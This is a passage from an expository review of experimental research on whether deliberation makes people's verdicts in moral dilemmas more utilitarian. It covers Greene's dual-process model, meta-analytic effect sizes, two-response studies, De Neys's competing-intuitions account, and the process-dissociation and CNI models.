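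The result for combined methods fits the model poorly. Using two methods together, such as a deadline and an instruction to answer quickly, should be more likely to reduce deliberation than using either alone. Yet in these studies, more deliberation went with slightly fewer utilitarian verdicts. This estimate depends heavily on two articles, one by Alejandro Rosas and David Aguilar-Pardo and the other by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, which supplied about three quarters of the participants.

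### Defending the model

Rehren considers several defences of Greene's model against these results, including that many studies used the wrong dilemmas. Greene's group had recommended testing the model only with personal dilemmas, preferably ones that divide opinion. This defence fails because both estimates for personal dilemmas in the table are close to zero and no higher than the overall figure.

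A better defence is that the methods often failed to change how people thought. Rehren replies that studies that passed a check on whether the method had worked did not differ significantly from the rest. This reply is weaker than it sounds, because only two of the 109 effects came from studies that failed such a check, and a study may pass a check based on response times even when deliberation has not changed. He also points out, correctly, that if most of the methods failed, their results cannot support the model either. Supporters therefore cannot cite the studies with favourable results, such as Suter and Hertwig's, while dismissing the others as badly designed.

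Some evidence suggests that cognitive load can interfere with reasoning without changing verdicts. *Moral dumbfounding* occurs when people stand by a moral judgment but cannot give reasons for it. *Cognitive Load Can Reduce Reason-Giving in a Moral Dumbfounding Task* describes a preregistered study of 1,686 people in which load reduced the number who gave reasons but did not change their judgments. Since the load did affect reason-giving, a weak method is a less likely explanation for the unchanged judgments.

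Another defence is that Rehren left out methods that might have supported the model better. He did not search for experiments on mood, which some psychologists use because sad people supposedly analyse information more carefully than happy ones. The two such studies he knew of gave no clear support. He also excluded research on the *foreign-language effect*, in which people judge dilemmas differently in a foreign language than in their native one. Some researchers think a foreign language encourages deliberation, but several studies have concluded that it doesn't, and that psychological distance and weaker emotions are more likely explanations. A rise in utilitarian verdicts would then support Greene's claim about emotion rather than his claim about deliberation. Reading a foreign language also takes effort, so it might act as a cognitive load, which under the model should make utilitarian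 verdicts less common.

Supporters of the model could also argue that sacrificial dilemmas measure utilitarian thinking badly. Rehren finds this persuasive but thinks it would also undermine most of the evidence for the model, which comes from the same dilemmas, including the brain scans and the studies of patients with prefrontal damage. Similarly, anyone who dismisses the meta-analysis because the original studies were small and rarely preregistered must also dismiss much of the evidence that favours the model.

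These replies cast doubt on the claim that deliberation generally moves people towards utilitarian verdicts, but they do not refute the whole theory. The drug and patient studies separately support the claim that emotion holds people back from harming others, and a pooled effect near zero doesn't weaken that evidence.

### Later experiments

Experiments reported since then have not clearly strengthened or weakened the case for the model. The clearest support comes from a thesis by Simpson (2024). Telling participants to rely on reason raised their utilitarian scores in dilemmas about sacrificing either someone else or oneself, and a preregistered study replicated the result. The replication makes chance an unlikely explanation, but the result could reflect a demand effect, because many people would take "reason" to mean weighing harms against benefits. A demand effect seems less likely to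 explain the self-sacrifice result, since the utilitarian answer there requires a personal sacrifice, although the dilemmas are imaginary and participants lose nothing by saying yes.

In *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?*, Zheng, Wang and Tian (2025) found the opposite of what Greene's model predicts. They gave 102 university students four dilemmas, each weighing one life against five and each in two versions, and asked them to remember a simple or complex dot pattern while they decided. In the action version of the trolley case, the participant could pull a lever to divert the trolley. In the omission version, a friend was about to pull the lever, and the participant could stop them. Letting the friend go ahead counted as the utilitarian choice.

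In the action versions, students with the complex pattern chose the sacrifice 71% of the time, and those with the simple pattern 57% of the time. In the omission versions, the figures were 70% and 75%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people who can think freely consider their own responsibility for the death and become more reluctant to cause it. If so, deliberation can strengthen a deontological verdict as well as a utilitarian one.

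A second study of 100 students found a similar effect where saving the larger group meant sacrificing a relative. Students chose to sacrifice the relative 50% of the time under high load and 34% of the time under low load. These results need replication, because studies with about 50 people in each group can reliably detect only fairly large effects. The complex pattern also may not have been very demanding. In the first study, students remembered it correctly 92% of the time, slightly more often than the other group remembered the simple one, though they had an extra second to look at it.

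Zhang and Huang (2026) studied everyday situations, rather than sacrificial dilemmas, in *The influence of self-relevance under time pressure on moral decision-making*. They found that students who had three seconds or less to decide chose to help others more often than students with no time limit.

### How large an effect is still possible

Before any correction for publication bias, the top of Rehren's interval is 0.12, roughly equivalent to a rise in approval from 50% to 55%. After the trim-and-fill correction it is 0.05, or a rise to about 52%. If we count only the studies with successful checks and leave them uncorrected, which is the most generous reasonable reading for Greene's model, the top of the interval is 0.21, or a rise to about 59%. Suter and Hertwig found gaps of 18 and 21 percentage points, well above all three limits.

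A researcher would need about 1,100 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.12, and about 4,400 for one of 0.06. The result would still apply only to the dilemmas in the study. The limits concern the average effect. Rehren's results vary widely, so effects could be larger in particular cases, and some of these could be opposite to the direction Greene predicts.

Changes of mind in opposite directions could also cancel out within a single dilemma. Białek and De Neys (2017), in *Dual processes and moral conflict*, tested whether people who give deontological verdicts recognise the utilitarian side of a dilemma without deliberating. Cognitive load did not make participants less sensitive to the conflict between the two sides. If intuition already makes both answers available, further thought could move people either way.

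## First answers and second thoughts

The corrective model is about individuals, but comparing a hurried group with an unhurried one gives only a total for each group. To test the model, researchers need both a first and a final answer from each person.

### Asking twice

In the *two-response method*, which Valerie Thompson and colleagues published in 2011, people answer each problem twice, first under pressure and then without it. *Adieu Bias*, a study of reasoning among French speakers, describes a typical procedure. Participants briefly see a pattern of four dots in a grid, which they have to remember. A problem then appears, and they have three seconds to give the first answer that comes to mind. The researchers chose this limit because a pretest showed that people needed about that long just to read the text, move the mouse and click. Participants then pick the dot pattern from four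 options, which shows whether they kept it in mind. Finally, they reconsider the problem for as long as they like and answer again.

People who answer a moral dilemma twice can approve both times, reject both times or switch in either direction. If the corrective model is right, most of those who approve the second time rejected the first time. The invented figures below, for two groups of 100 people, show why totals alone can't test this.

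| First answer, then final answer | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reject, reject | 50 | 20 |
| Approve, approve | 40 | 10 |
| Reject, approve | 10 | 40 |
| Approve, reject | 0 | 30 |
| Total approving at first | 40 | 40 |
| Total approving at the end | 50 | 50 |

Approval rises from 40% to 50% in both groups. But in Group A, 40 of the 50 people who approved in the end had approved from the start, while in Group B only 10 had. The corrective model fits Group B much better than Group A.

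Real participants look more like Group A. *The intuitive greater good* (Bago and De Neys, 2019) used the method in four studies of moral dilemmas. In more than 70% of the cases where people gave a utilitarian verdict after reflection, they had already given it under pressure. Some people changed from rejection to approval, but these cases were "the exception rather than the rule". Their earlier paper, *Fast logic?*, found the same with reasoning problems, where people who ended with the right answer had often given it at once. Studies of selfish and generous choices show a similar pattern.

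The 70% figure counts against the corrective model because the model predicts that few people will approve under pressure. The figure does not by itself show that people stick to their first view. If 80% of people approved at first and everyone then chose a final answer without regard to the first, 80% of the final approvals would still follow an initial approval.

The result is also compatible with a fairly large effect of deliberation, although the lecture notes *Conflicting Evidence against a Dual-Process Theory of Moral Judgement* treat it as an obstacle to using Suter and Hertwig's experiment as evidence for a dual-process theory. Approval in the high-conflict dilemmas was 48% under the deadline and 69% after the wait. If the people who waited would at first have answered like the hurried group, and none of them changed from approval to rejection, then 48 of every 69 who finally approved,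 or 70%, would have approved from the start, even though deliberation raised approval by 21 percentage points.

### Doubt among people who reject the sacrifice

Someone who rejects a sacrifice may still feel drawn to accepting it. *Dual processes and moral conflict* tested for this in three online studies with 650 people in total. Each participant judged four dilemmas, two of them in a reversed version. In one ordinary version, a missile is heading for an airliner with 50 passengers. A commander can save the airliner by changing its course, but the missile will then destroy a plane behind it with ten people on board. In the reversed version, the first plane carries ten people and the second carries 50, so acting would kill more people than it saved.

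People who rejected the ordinary sacrifice were less confident in that answer than in their answer to the reversed version, where nothing favours acting. The difference was about 0.65 points on a seven-point scale in each of the first two studies. If they had ignored the numbers, they should have been equally sure of both answers. The third study asked instead how hard the decision was and how conflicted people felt, and both ratings were about 0.6 points higher for the ordinary version.

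Białek and De Neys used cognitive load to find out whether this doubt depends on deliberation. Half of the participants had to remember five scattered dots while they judged, and the other half only four dots in a line. The three possible orders of processing lead to different predictions:

- If deliberation comes later and is optional, people who reject the sacrifice have never weighed the numbers and should feel no conflict.
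- If intuition and deliberation start together, they should feel conflict, but remembering the harder pattern should reduce it.
- If the numbers register intuitively, they should feel as much conflict with the harder pattern as with the easy one.

The results matched the last prediction. Among people who rejected the sacrifice, the pooled data were about 43 times more probable if load made no difference to their sense of conflict than if it did. The dots also did not distract participants so much that they just guessed. In the first study, 80% of answers favoured acting in the ordinary versions and 12% in the reversed ones, whereas guessing would have produced equal rates in both.

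This is good evidence that people can take in the number of lives with little effort, at least in these dilemmas. In the four dilemmas, the agent pulled a lever, redirected an aircraft, flipped a switch or set off dynamite, but never had to push a victim. People might take in the numbers less easily in cases like Footbridge, where the aversion is stronger. Participants had no deadline and typically took 15 to 24 seconds to read the second part of the story and answer, which is enough time for some deliberation even while remembering the dots. The researchers also excluded about a quarter of each sample for errors in the memory task, applying an extra rule to the group with the harder pattern, so the two groups may no longer have been strictly comparable.

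Noticing the numbers is also easier than acting on them. In the first study, load made people less willing to say they would perform the act, but it did not reduce approval in the other two, where people judged whether the act was morally acceptable. Białek and De Neys accept that people may sometimes need to deliberate to settle the conflict in favour of the greater number. They claim only that people can notice the conflict without deliberating.

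### Competing intuitions

These findings led to a different account of how people reach a verdict. De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, proposes that a dilemma can set off two intuitions at once. Reading that someone will be killed prompts the thought that the act is wrong, and reading that five others will otherwise die prompts the thought that it is acceptable. Each intuition has a strength between 0 and 1, and the person's uncertainty, U, depends on the difference between them:

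U = 1 − |I₁ − I₂|

The vertical bars mean that only the size of the difference counts. If one person's intuition against pushing has strength 0.9 and their intuition in favour has strength 0.3, U is 0.4. If another person's strengths are 0.7 and 0.6, U is 0.9. People start to deliberate when U rises above a threshold, and otherwise they give the answer the stronger intuition favours. With a threshold of 0.7, the first person would reject the push at once and the second would stop to think.

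Deliberation then changes the strengths. The second person might look for a reason not to push, find a convincing one and end up with strengths of 0.9 and 0.5. U is then 0.6, so they stop deliberating and reject the push, having justified the answer they already favoured. They could also have suppressed the stronger intuition or thought of a new option. On this account, deliberation does not inherently favour either answer, which would explain why experiments that encourage or prevent it have small average effects.

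De Neys thinks that utilitarian intuitions come from practice. A child may at first have to work out that helping more people is better, but after enough repetition the thought comes without effort. Past reasoning has then become intuition, whereas in the usual picture intuition comes first and reasoning refines it.

He also has a theoretical argument against the corrective model. If people can reach the utilitarian answer only by deliberating, it is unclear how they know when to start, since they can't notice that their first reaction conflicts with an answer they haven't worked out yet. Constant deliberation in the background wouldn't solve the problem. It would waste effort on easy questions, and people would still have to wait for the slower process before they could trust the faster one. If both answers are available intuitively, people can notice the conflict between them and take it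 as a signal to deliberate.

The argument is less decisive than it looks, because in De Neys's own formula a single weak intuition can also trigger deliberation. If the only intuition that comes to mind has a strength of 0.2, U is 0.8 and the person starts to deliberate. A defender of the corrective model could say that people deliberate about Footbridge because their first reaction doesn't feel quite convincing, even if they have no utilitarian intuition. That would explain why they start deliberating, but not why so many give a utilitarian answer under pressure.

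People's feelings about their first answers provide some independent support for the new model. In *Metacognition in moral decisions*, Vega, Mata and colleagues (2021) ran two studies in which participants judged dilemmas quickly, said how right each answer felt and then reconsidered. This *feeling of rightness* predicted whether they changed the answer and how long they spent rethinking it. Utilitarian first answers did not consistently feel more or less right than deontological ones. Extreme judgments in either direction were faster and felt more right than moderate ones, as we would expect if one intuition was much stronger than the other.

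The model's main weakness is its flexibility. Nobody can measure the strength of an intuition independently of the answers, response times and feelings that the model is supposed to explain. Zheng and colleagues designed their load experiments partly to test the idea, but the model could have accommodated a fall in utilitarian choices in the action versions as easily as the rise they found. The formula also leaves out the overall strength of the intuitions. Two weak intuitions of 0.1 produce the same uncertainty as two strong ones of 0.9, although someone torn between two terrible options would presumably think harder than someone who barely cares.

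### Can we trust the two answers?

The two-response method requires the first answer to involve no deliberation. De Neys concedes that researchers can never be sure of this, because no particular time limit or memory load marks the point where intuition ends. So a determined supporter of the corrective model can always say that the people who approved under pressure had deliberated a little.

There are two good replies to the objection that people still deliberate a little before giving their first answers. First, a shorter deadline and a harder memory task should make that deliberation rarer, but they have generally left the results unchanged, including in the work on moral dilemmas. Second, the earlier experiments that supported the corrective model relied on the same kinds of pressure, usually one at a time. If a deadline and a memory task together fail to prevent deliberation, a deadline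 alone can't have prevented it in those experiments.

Cognitive load may also affect first answers in ways that have nothing to do with intuition. In a 2017 study cited in the lecture notes, load made people more reluctant to act but no less sensitive to consequences. This is compatible with Bago and De Neys's findings. According to the lecture notes, the two conflict because Bago and De Neys's participants should then have given fewer utilitarian answers under load, but a modest drop in first approvals would still leave most final approvals preceded by an initial approval. If anything, the drop would strengthen the case against the corrective model, because some people would have rejected the sacrifice at first only out of reluctance to act, and the researchers would have counted their later approval as a correction.

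More worryingly, the first answer may anchor the second, because people like to be consistent or can't be bothered to reconsider. Suppose that 40 of 100 people approve at first, and that 30 of the other 60 would change their minds if they had not already given an answer. Without anchoring, 70 people would approve in the end, 57% of whom had approved at first. If anchoring kept 20 of those 30 from changing their minds, the method would hide most of the corrections. Only 50 people would approve in the end, 80% of whom had approved at first.

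Experiments that ask for only one answer make anchoring on that scale unlikely. Participants have no earlier answer to defend, so if anchoring were that strong, people with time to think should approve more often than hurried people, by 30 percentage points in this example. Rehren's pooled estimate for such experiments was equivalent to about three points. Some of those experiments may have failed to change how much people deliberated, so the comparison can't rule out a smaller bias. Anchoring also can't affect first answers, so it can't explain why people approve under pressure.

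A change of answer is also ambiguous evidence of deliberation. In De Neys's model, intuitions take time to build up and fade. If someone's concern for the five grows slightly more slowly than their horror at the push, they may reject the push after three seconds and approve of it after ten without any effortful thought. So some of the minority who switch from rejection to approval may not have corrected themselves by deliberating.

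### What Greene gave up and what he kept

Białek and De Neys noted that Greene's theory may always have allowed for two intuitions, since understanding a dilemma requires seeing a reason for each side. Greene instead revised the theory openly in *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* (2023), a reply to De Neys. He accepted that sacrificial dilemmas do not set a fast process against a slow one, though he had long described the theory in those terms. He now thought that its supporters might have to drop the idea that the deontological response starts earlier.

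He did not accept that there are just two intuitions of the same kind. His main evidence is that damage to different parts of the brain moves verdicts in opposite directions. Besides the studies of prefrontal and hippocampal damage, he cites one in which patients with damage to a part of the amygdala involved in goal-directed decisions gave more deontological verdicts. These opposite shifts are hard to explain if both kinds of verdict depend on the same things. But they don't quite establish two separate processes, because a single process that weighs two inputs could also shift either way, depending on which input the damage weakened.

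Greene also argues that the deontological response is still more intuitive in the sense that it is a feeling that the act is wrong. People don't notice that personal force strengthens this feeling, and they find its influence hard to defend. The utilitarian response, on his account, rests on an explicit understanding of harms and benefits, even if people reach it with hardly any deliberation. The contrast is then about the kind of reason a person could give rather than speed, which makes it less clear-cut. Someone who refuses to push because people should not be used as tools can state their reason as clearly as someone who counts the lives.

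If the theory is revised so that neither response comes first, it no longer implies that rushing people will make them more deontological, and the weak results of time-pressure experiments stop counting against it. But supporters can then no longer cite the favourable results as confirmation, so the case for two processes has to rest mainly on studies of patients and drugs, and on other evidence that does not depend on how long people think.

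## Separating concern for outcomes, respect for norms and reluctance to act

Like the experiments on deliberation, most of the patient and drug studies are weakened by relying on a single yes-or-no verdict. If a distracting task lowers approval, people may have become less concerned about outcomes, more averse to harm or more reluctant to act. Psychologists have two methods for estimating these tendencies separately. In both, they give people several versions of each dilemma and examine which changes to the story alter the answers.

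### Process dissociation

Conway and Gawronski (2013), in *Deontological and utilitarian inclinations in moral decision making*, adapted *process dissociation*, a method the memory researcher Larry Jacoby published in 1991. Their adaptation needs two versions of each dilemma. In the *incongruent* version, the harm prevents something worse, as when a police officer could torture a suspect to find kidnapped children. Concern for outcomes favours the harm, and aversion to harming people opposes it. In the *congruent* version, the harm outweighs the benefit, for instance because the suspect has only stolen some paintings, so both considerations oppose the harm.

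The method assumes that outcomes determine a person's answer with probability U. When they do, the person rejects the harm in the congruent version and accepts it in the incongruent one. When they do not, aversion to harm determines the answer with probability D, and the person rejects the harm in both versions. If neither consideration has any effect, the person accepts the harm in both. This gives two equations:

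P(reject harm | congruent) = U + (1 − U) × D

P(reject harm | incongruent) = (1 − U) × D

Subtracting the second from the first leaves U, and dividing the second by 1 − U leaves D:

U = P(reject harm | congruent) − P(reject harm | incongruent)

D = P(reject harm | incongruent) / (1 − U)

Suppose Anna rejects 90% of the congruent harms and 60% of the incongruent ones. Her U is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30, and her D is 0.60 / 0.70 = 0.86. Ben rejects 70% of the congruent harms and 60% of the incongruent ones, so his U is 0.10 and his D is 0.67. An ordinary experiment, which uses only incongruent dilemmas, would show no difference between them, since both approve of 40% of the sacrifices. But Ben is both less concerned about outcomes and less averse to harm than Anna, and in incongruent dilemmas these two differences cancel out.

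Real differences between people can cancel out in the same way. Conway and Gawronski found that people who cared more about being moral scored higher on both U and D. Conway notes in his exchange with Kahane that most findings of this kind disappear when researchers look only at standard sacrificial verdicts.

### The CNI model

In process dissociation, rejecting the harm means doing nothing in both versions of a dilemma, so D can reflect a general reluctance to act as well as respect for moral norms. Gawronski, Armstrong and colleagues tried to separate the two in *Consequences, norms, and generalized inaction in moral dilemmas* (2017). Their *CNI model* adds two versions in which a moral norm requires action instead of forbidding it.

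The model has three parameters. With probability C, the consequences determine the answer, and the person acts only if acting does more good than harm. If they do not, then with probability N the norm determines it, and the person acts only if the norm requires it. If neither does, the person does nothing with probability I and acts with probability 1 − I. An I of 0.5 means no general preference, and a higher value means a preference for inaction. The chance that a person acts for neither reason is

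r = (1 − C) × (1 − N) × (1 − I)

and the probability of acting in each version follows from it.

| Norm | Acting does more | Example | Probability of acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbids acting | Good than harm | Torture a suspect to find kidnapped children | C + r |
| Forbids acting | Harm than good | Torture a suspect over stolen paintings | r |
| Requires acting | Good than harm | Report a partner who is torturing a suspect over stolen paintings | C + (1 − C)N + r |
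| Requires acting | Harm than good | Report a partner who is torturing a suspect to find kidnapped children | (1 − C)N + r |

If C is 0.2, N is 0.3 and I is 0.5, people act in 48%, 28%, 72% and 52% of cases, in the order of the table. If I rises to 0.6 while C and N stay the same, each figure falls by about six points. A researcher who used only the first version, the standard sacrificial dilemma, would see that figure fall from 48% to 42% and might conclude that people had become less concerned about outcomes.

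Ordinary verdicts seem to mix concern for outcomes (C), respect for norms (N) and reluctance to act (I). In *On the validity of the CNI model of moral decision-making*, Gawronski, Conway and colleagues (2020) used people's C, N and I scores from half of a set of dilemmas to predict their standard verdicts in the other half. They ran eight tests on data from four studies. Higher N went with fewer utilitarian verdicts in all eight, higher C with more in seven, and higher I with fewer in four. The result for I may have been weaker because individual I scores were much less reliable than C and N scores. Those studies used 48 dilemmas. In an online discussion of *Consequences, Norms, and Generalized Inaction in Moral Dilemmas*, Gawronski acknowledged that the original set of 24 was too small to score individuals and could only be used to compare groups.

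### What load and time change

Conway and Gawronski's experiments fitted Greene's theory well. Cognitive load lowered U but didn't change D, while a task designed to increase empathy raised D but didn't change U. If load had made people more negative about every proposal, D should have risen too. But later studies found at most a small effect on U. In Rehren's meta-analysis, the pooled effect of deliberation was g = 0.11.

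The 2017 paper reported two load experiments with 194 people each, analysed with the CNI model.

| Parameter | First study, low load | First study, high load | Second study, low load | Second study, high load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C (consequences) | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| N (norms) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| I (inaction) | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.55 |

Only the changes in I, the measure of reluctance to act, were statistically significant. Gawronski's group concluded that cognitive load makes people more reluctant to act, and that earlier researchers had mistaken this reluctance for a failure of cost-benefit reasoning.

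That conclusion is slightly too strong. C fell in both studies, and a simple combination of the two tests gives a p of about 0.07, just short of significance. A stronger preference for inaction also doesn't explain the 2013 result. Gawronski and colleagues state that such a preference lowers U in standard dilemmas, but their equations imply otherwise. If the CNI model is correct, process dissociation gives U = C and D = N + (1 − N) × I, so a rise in I should raise D and leave U unchanged. Conway and Gawronski found that load lowered U and left D unchanged. The two sets of results conflict, and the simplest reading is that load has a small effect on concern for outcomes, which only some studies detect.

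The effect on inaction is also uncertain. In the experiments by Zheng and colleagues, cognitive load made students more willing to pull the lever, but they used only four basic dilemmas, while Gawronski's group used six.

Kroneisen and Steghaus (2021), in *The influence of decision time on sensitivity for consequences, moral norms*, extended the approach from load to decision time. Effects of time on these parameters need careful interpretation because people who hurry may also answer carelessly, which lowers both C and N. If hurrying turned a fifth of all answers into coin flips, a true C of 0.20 and N of 0.30 would appear as 0.16 and 0.23, even though nobody had changed their mind about what matters. A change in one parameter alone is more informative. For example, experiments described in PsyPost's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* found that thinking about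 reasons raised N but had no consistent effect on C or I.

### Disputes about the dilemmas

Baron and Goodwin (2020), in *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, object that reluctance to act can be part of deontological thinking rather than an alternative to it. Many deontologists hold that doing harm is worse than allowing it, and anyone who follows the rule "first, do no harm" will often choose to do nothing. On this view, the 2017 cognitive load results could support Greene, since load made people more deontological in one sense.

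Gawronski and colleagues accept that a preference for inaction can count as deontological, but reply that it differs from following norms because the two lead to opposite choices when a norm requires action. The two measures also moved in opposite directions when the researchers asked people whether they would perform an act instead of whether it was acceptable. N, the measure for norms, fell from 0.39 to 0.33 in one study and from 0.32 to 0.23 in another, while I, the measure for inaction, rose from 0.48 to 0.61 and from 0.44 to 0.58. The first drop in N was not quite significant, but the pattern is a good reason to measure the two separately.

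Another objection, which is harder to answer, is that the norm against killing a patient for his organs is much stronger than the norm requiring a surgeon to stop a colleague from doing so. Stopping a colleague also has other consequences, such as weakening lines of authority. Gawronski and colleagues reply that the model's I parameter captures any difference in strength. But then I partly measures how strong the norms are, so a high value no longer shows that people dislike acting as such.

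Research on vaccination suggests that a general dislike of acting explains only part of people's reluctance. In 1990, Ilana Ritov and Baron found that many people opposed vaccinating children if the vaccine would kill some of them, even when it would prevent more deaths than it caused. Opposition was much weaker if the children it killed were ones the disease could have killed anyway. The act and the number of deaths were the same in both cases, so people must have objected to something about causing those particular deaths.

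Baron and Goodwin's main evidence comes from the congruent dilemmas, in which norms and consequences favour the same choice. In one of the 2017 studies, about 30% of answers to these dilemmas went against both. In the model, such "perverse" answers reflect a general preference for acting or not acting, but the participants may just have understood the story differently from the researchers. In one dilemma, the participant decides whether to approve a ransom that will save a journalist from beheading but let guerrillas buy weapons. The researchers assumed that a norm favours paying, yet many people believe in a norm against paying ransoms.

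To test this, Baron and Goodwin asked 100 people what the person in each of several dilemmas should do, and also what the norms and the consequences favoured. In the ransom dilemma and another from the 2017 set, 26% to 40% of answers to the congruent versions were perverse by the researchers' classification, but only 4% to 9% were perverse by the participants' own.

This shows that many participants did not see the dilemmas as the researchers intended, but it may overstate the misunderstanding. People tend to adjust their beliefs to fit their choices, so some may have decided first and then reported norms and consequences that justified the decision. Baron and Goodwin found signs of this in a second experiment, where participants tended to judge that norms and consequences favoured the same option in dilemmas meant to make them conflict. Faster participants also gave more perverse answers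 (the correlation with response time was −0.63), so some of these answers were probably careless.

Gawronski and colleagues checked each dilemma and agreed that the ransom story was unsuitable. Changing its norm had no effect on answers in six of eight studies and the wrong effect in the other two. The other five dilemmas generally worked as intended. When they removed the ransom story and repeated their 24 comparisons between groups, 23 led to the same conclusion, including the two that had shown load effects on inaction. This only partly answers Baron and Goodwin's complaint that the load effect came largely from one item. Estimating the effect separately for each dilemma would answer it more directly.

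The order of the steps in the model is also arbitrary. The equations let norms matter only if consequences have not already determined the answer, and the data cannot show whether that is right. Reversing the order changed the parameter estimates but few of the conclusions, and cognitive load still significantly changed only the I parameter, which measures reluctance to act.

### Whether the models assume what they should test

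Quinlan and Cohen make the more basic objection that anyone who labels verdicts as utilitarian or deontological must assume that people use no other kind of reasoning, that each kind always leads to the same choice, and that people never misapply it. They argue that both process dissociation and the CNI model build in versions of these assumptions, so neither can test the theory that relies on them.

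The assumption about mistakes is the most serious problem. Suppose that Carla always tries to choose the best outcome but misjudges one dilemma in five. She rejects 80% of the congruent harms and 20% of the incongruent ones, so her U is 0.60 and her D is 0.50. That D suggests a considerable aversion to harm, though she has none. If distraction makes her misjudge three dilemmas in ten, her U falls to 0.40 and her D stays at 0.50. Conway and Gawronski found the same pattern under cognitive load, but in Carla's case it comes entirely from mistakes.

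The CNI model would describe Carla better. It would give her an N of zero but still treat her extra mistakes as a loss of concern for consequences.

Quinlan and Cohen are right that neither model can establish that two processes exist. Their suggestion that the models' results merely reflect built-in assumptions is less convincing. The CNI model has to reproduce four rates of action with three parameters, so it can fail to fit the data. It failed in only two of the 23 published studies in which Gawronski's group used the original dilemmas. Mistakes alone also wouldn't explain why increasing empathy raised D without changing U.

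Gawronski and colleagues present the CNI model as a description of behaviour and make no claim about what goes on in people's minds. This answers part of the objection, but it limits what the results can show. A high C means that people's answers change with the consequences, and either careful calculation or an immediate feeling could produce that change.

### Harming a few and helping everyone

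The separate estimates are most useful for explaining why people with antisocial traits approve of more sacrifices. In one of the 2017 studies, researchers compared people with low and high psychopathy scores.

| Parameter | Low psychopathy | High psychopathy |
|---|---|---|
| C | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| N | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| I | 0.59 | 0.53 |

Entering these values in the equation for the standard dilemma gives 46% approval in the low group and 54% in the high group. The high group approves more often even though consequences influence its answers only half as much. In a companion study, the difference in C was smaller and not significant, but N again fell by about half. Conway's explanation, in Conway and Kahane, is that such people will cause harm for even the flimsiest reason.

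Carelessness could produce a similar pattern, since it lowers both C and N. But Dillon Luke and Gawronski later traced some of the differences to a poor understanding of society's moral standards and others to indifference towards them. Inattention would not readily explain why the reasons differed.

Even someone with a high C may not be a utilitarian. Conway reports that among 273 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, those who called themselves consequentialists approved of sacrifices more often than deontologists and virtue ethicists did. But utilitarians also typically think we should give up a great deal to help distant strangers, and Kahane argues that we can infer little or nothing about people's willingness to sacrifice their own income or life from their willingness to push someone off a bridge.

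The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, which Kahane and colleagues introduced in *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, measures two attitudes separately. *Instrumental harm* is the view that harming innocent people can be right if it helps more people. *Impartial beneficence* is the view that everyone's welfare matters equally and that morality can demand large personal sacrifices for strangers. Bago and colleagues gave their participants this questionnaire.

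Valerio Capraro, Jim Everett and Brian Earp found that encouraging people to rely on intuition lowered their support for instrumental harm but not for impartial beneficence. If deliberation made people more utilitarian in general, relying on intuition should have lowered both. The result suggests that deliberation, where it has any effect, mainly makes people more willing to accept harm to a few. A demand effect is possible, but it would not easily explain why only one attitude changed.

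### Asking people how they decided

The Decision Process Scale of Cheung and colleagues asks people how they made a decision instead of inferring the process from a pattern of choices. After deciding what to do in a dilemma, people rate twelve statements from 0 to 100, with three statements each on relying on rules, consequences, intuition and deliberation. For example, they rate how far they trusted their gut feeling and how important it was to break no rules.

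Cheung and colleagues gave the scale to 380 people who had read realistic dilemmas, such as whether a surgeon should give a donor heart to the next patient on the waiting list or to a younger patient with a better chance of survival. In half of the dilemmas, acting meant following the rule, so a preference for inaction would not be mistaken for respect for rules.

| Correlation between reported reliance on | r |
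|---|---|
| Deliberation and consequences | 0.68 |
| Intuition and rules | −0.31 |
| Intuition and consequences | 0.37 |
| Deliberation and rules | −0.03 |
| Rules and consequences | −0.50 |

Greene's theory predicts the first correlation. The second is the opposite of what a simple version of the theory predicts, since people who relied more on rules reported using intuition less. Cheung and colleagues point out that Greene's theory can allow for this, because consciously applying a rule is itself a kind of reasoning. The last correlation shows that people who relied more on rules tended to rely less on consequences, even though the two form separate scales.

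The correlation between deliberation and consequences is probably too high because the two measures overlap. One deliberation statement measures how far people considered the consequences of their decision, and one consequences statement measures how far they based their choice on those consequences. Someone who thought hard about whether a rule applied might therefore get a low deliberation score.

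People who reported more deliberation were only somewhat more likely to choose the option with the better consequences, and this link disappeared once the researchers controlled for people's reported reliance on rules and on consequences. Those two ratings predicted choices strongly, which is unsurprising because people gave them just after choosing and may have wanted to appear consistent. Reported intuition and deliberation were not significantly related to response times, perhaps because people spent much of that time reading the long dilemmas.

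## Whether reflective people give more utilitarian verdicts

Psychologists can also study deliberation by comparing people who differ in how much they usually reflect. If deliberation supports utilitarian verdicts, as Greene claims, habitually reflective people should approve of more sacrifices than other people do. These comparisons support his theory more than the experiments with deadlines and distractions do, but the correlations are weak and can't show that reflection causes the verdicts.

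### A test with tempting wrong answers

Most of these studies use the Cognitive Reflection Test, which Shane Frederick published in 2005. In its best-known question, a bat and a ball cost €1.10 together, and the bat costs €1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost €1.10 and the pair €1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents, which is easy to work out once someone doubts the first answer.

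Scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test reflect more than a readiness to doubt first answers. They correlate at about 0.42 with general intelligence, as Bostyn, De Keersmaecker and colleagues note in *Bright mind, moral mind?* (2019). The test also requires some skill with numbers, and some researchers think it measures little else. Simpson cites an experiment that suggests otherwise, in which cognitive load made people worse at the test but not at equally hard arithmetic without a tempting wrong answer.

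Skill with numbers may still explain the link between reflection test scores and utilitarian verdicts. In *Can induced reflection affect moral decision-making?*, Spears, Okan and colleagues gave people in Spain either the reflection test or a numeracy test with no tempting wrong answers, followed by three moral dilemmas. Among the roughly 100 people who took each test without feedback, higher scores on either test predicted more utilitarian choices.

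Familiarity is another problem. Gouiran and Cova (2024), in *Intellectually Rigorous but Morally Tolerant*, found that only 196 of their 455 online participants had previously seen no more than one of the three questions. With so few questions, the scores are also noisy. In Simpson's studies, their reliability ranged from 0.46 to 0.67, where 1 would mean no measurement error. Noise in the test weakens a correlation:

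observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

With a reliability of 0.47, a true correlation of 0.35 would appear as only 0.24.

### Correlations with several kinds of reasoning

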